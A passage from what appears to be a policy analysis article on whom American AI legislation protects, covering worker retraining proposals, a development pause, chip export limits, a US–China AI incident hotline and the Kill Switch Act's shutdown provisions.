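It is easier to tell whom a law protects than why legislators wrote it. Several American proposals would help people who lose out from AI even if there is never a catastrophe. Crowell & Moring describe a plan by Mark Warner for a fund to pay for retraining, tuition and grants to employers who keep their staff. Warner and Mike Rounds, a Republican, have also proposed a commission on how to support workers as AI changes the job market. Congress has passed neither. Policymakers have given less attention to the people whom precautions would hurt. Casar praised AI's "medical breakthroughs", but the kind of pause he wants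 could delay them for some patients, and he did not propose anything to help those patients.

Some experimental evidence suggests that politicians care about the people who would fare worst. Ambuehl and his co-authors asked German legislators to choose between options that people ranked differently. The legislators cared much more about sparing people their least-favoured outcome than about giving them their favourite, and the public's choices were largely similar. In AI policy, that attitude would favour slower growth if it spared people a disaster. It might also favour protecting one person's job over making many others slightly richer.

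American policymakers working on AI mostly treat foreigners as rivals. In December 2026, the restriction most likely to pass was a tighter limit on selling advanced chips to China, which leaders of both parties wanted to add to the annual defence bill. Its supporters mainly argue that it protects Americans, though it might also make the world safer by slowing one competitor. However, the Sanders–Casar bill would have the government seek international agreements to ban superintelligence, and the congressman Ro Khanna wants the US to agree on inspections and safety standards with China. In September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a channel for AI incidents, similar to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 after the Cuban Missile Crisis. A hotline can protect people in both countries even if their governments dislike each other.

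The Kill Switch Act also gives people abroad a little protection. Its threshold of ten deaths applies to anyone, not only Americans. Before writing the rules, the department would have to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, and whether companies should be able to move services to a backup or an older version first. Those provisions could matter a great deal to a hospital in Nairobi that relies on an American model, but the bill leaves the decision to officials in Washington and gives the hospital no say.
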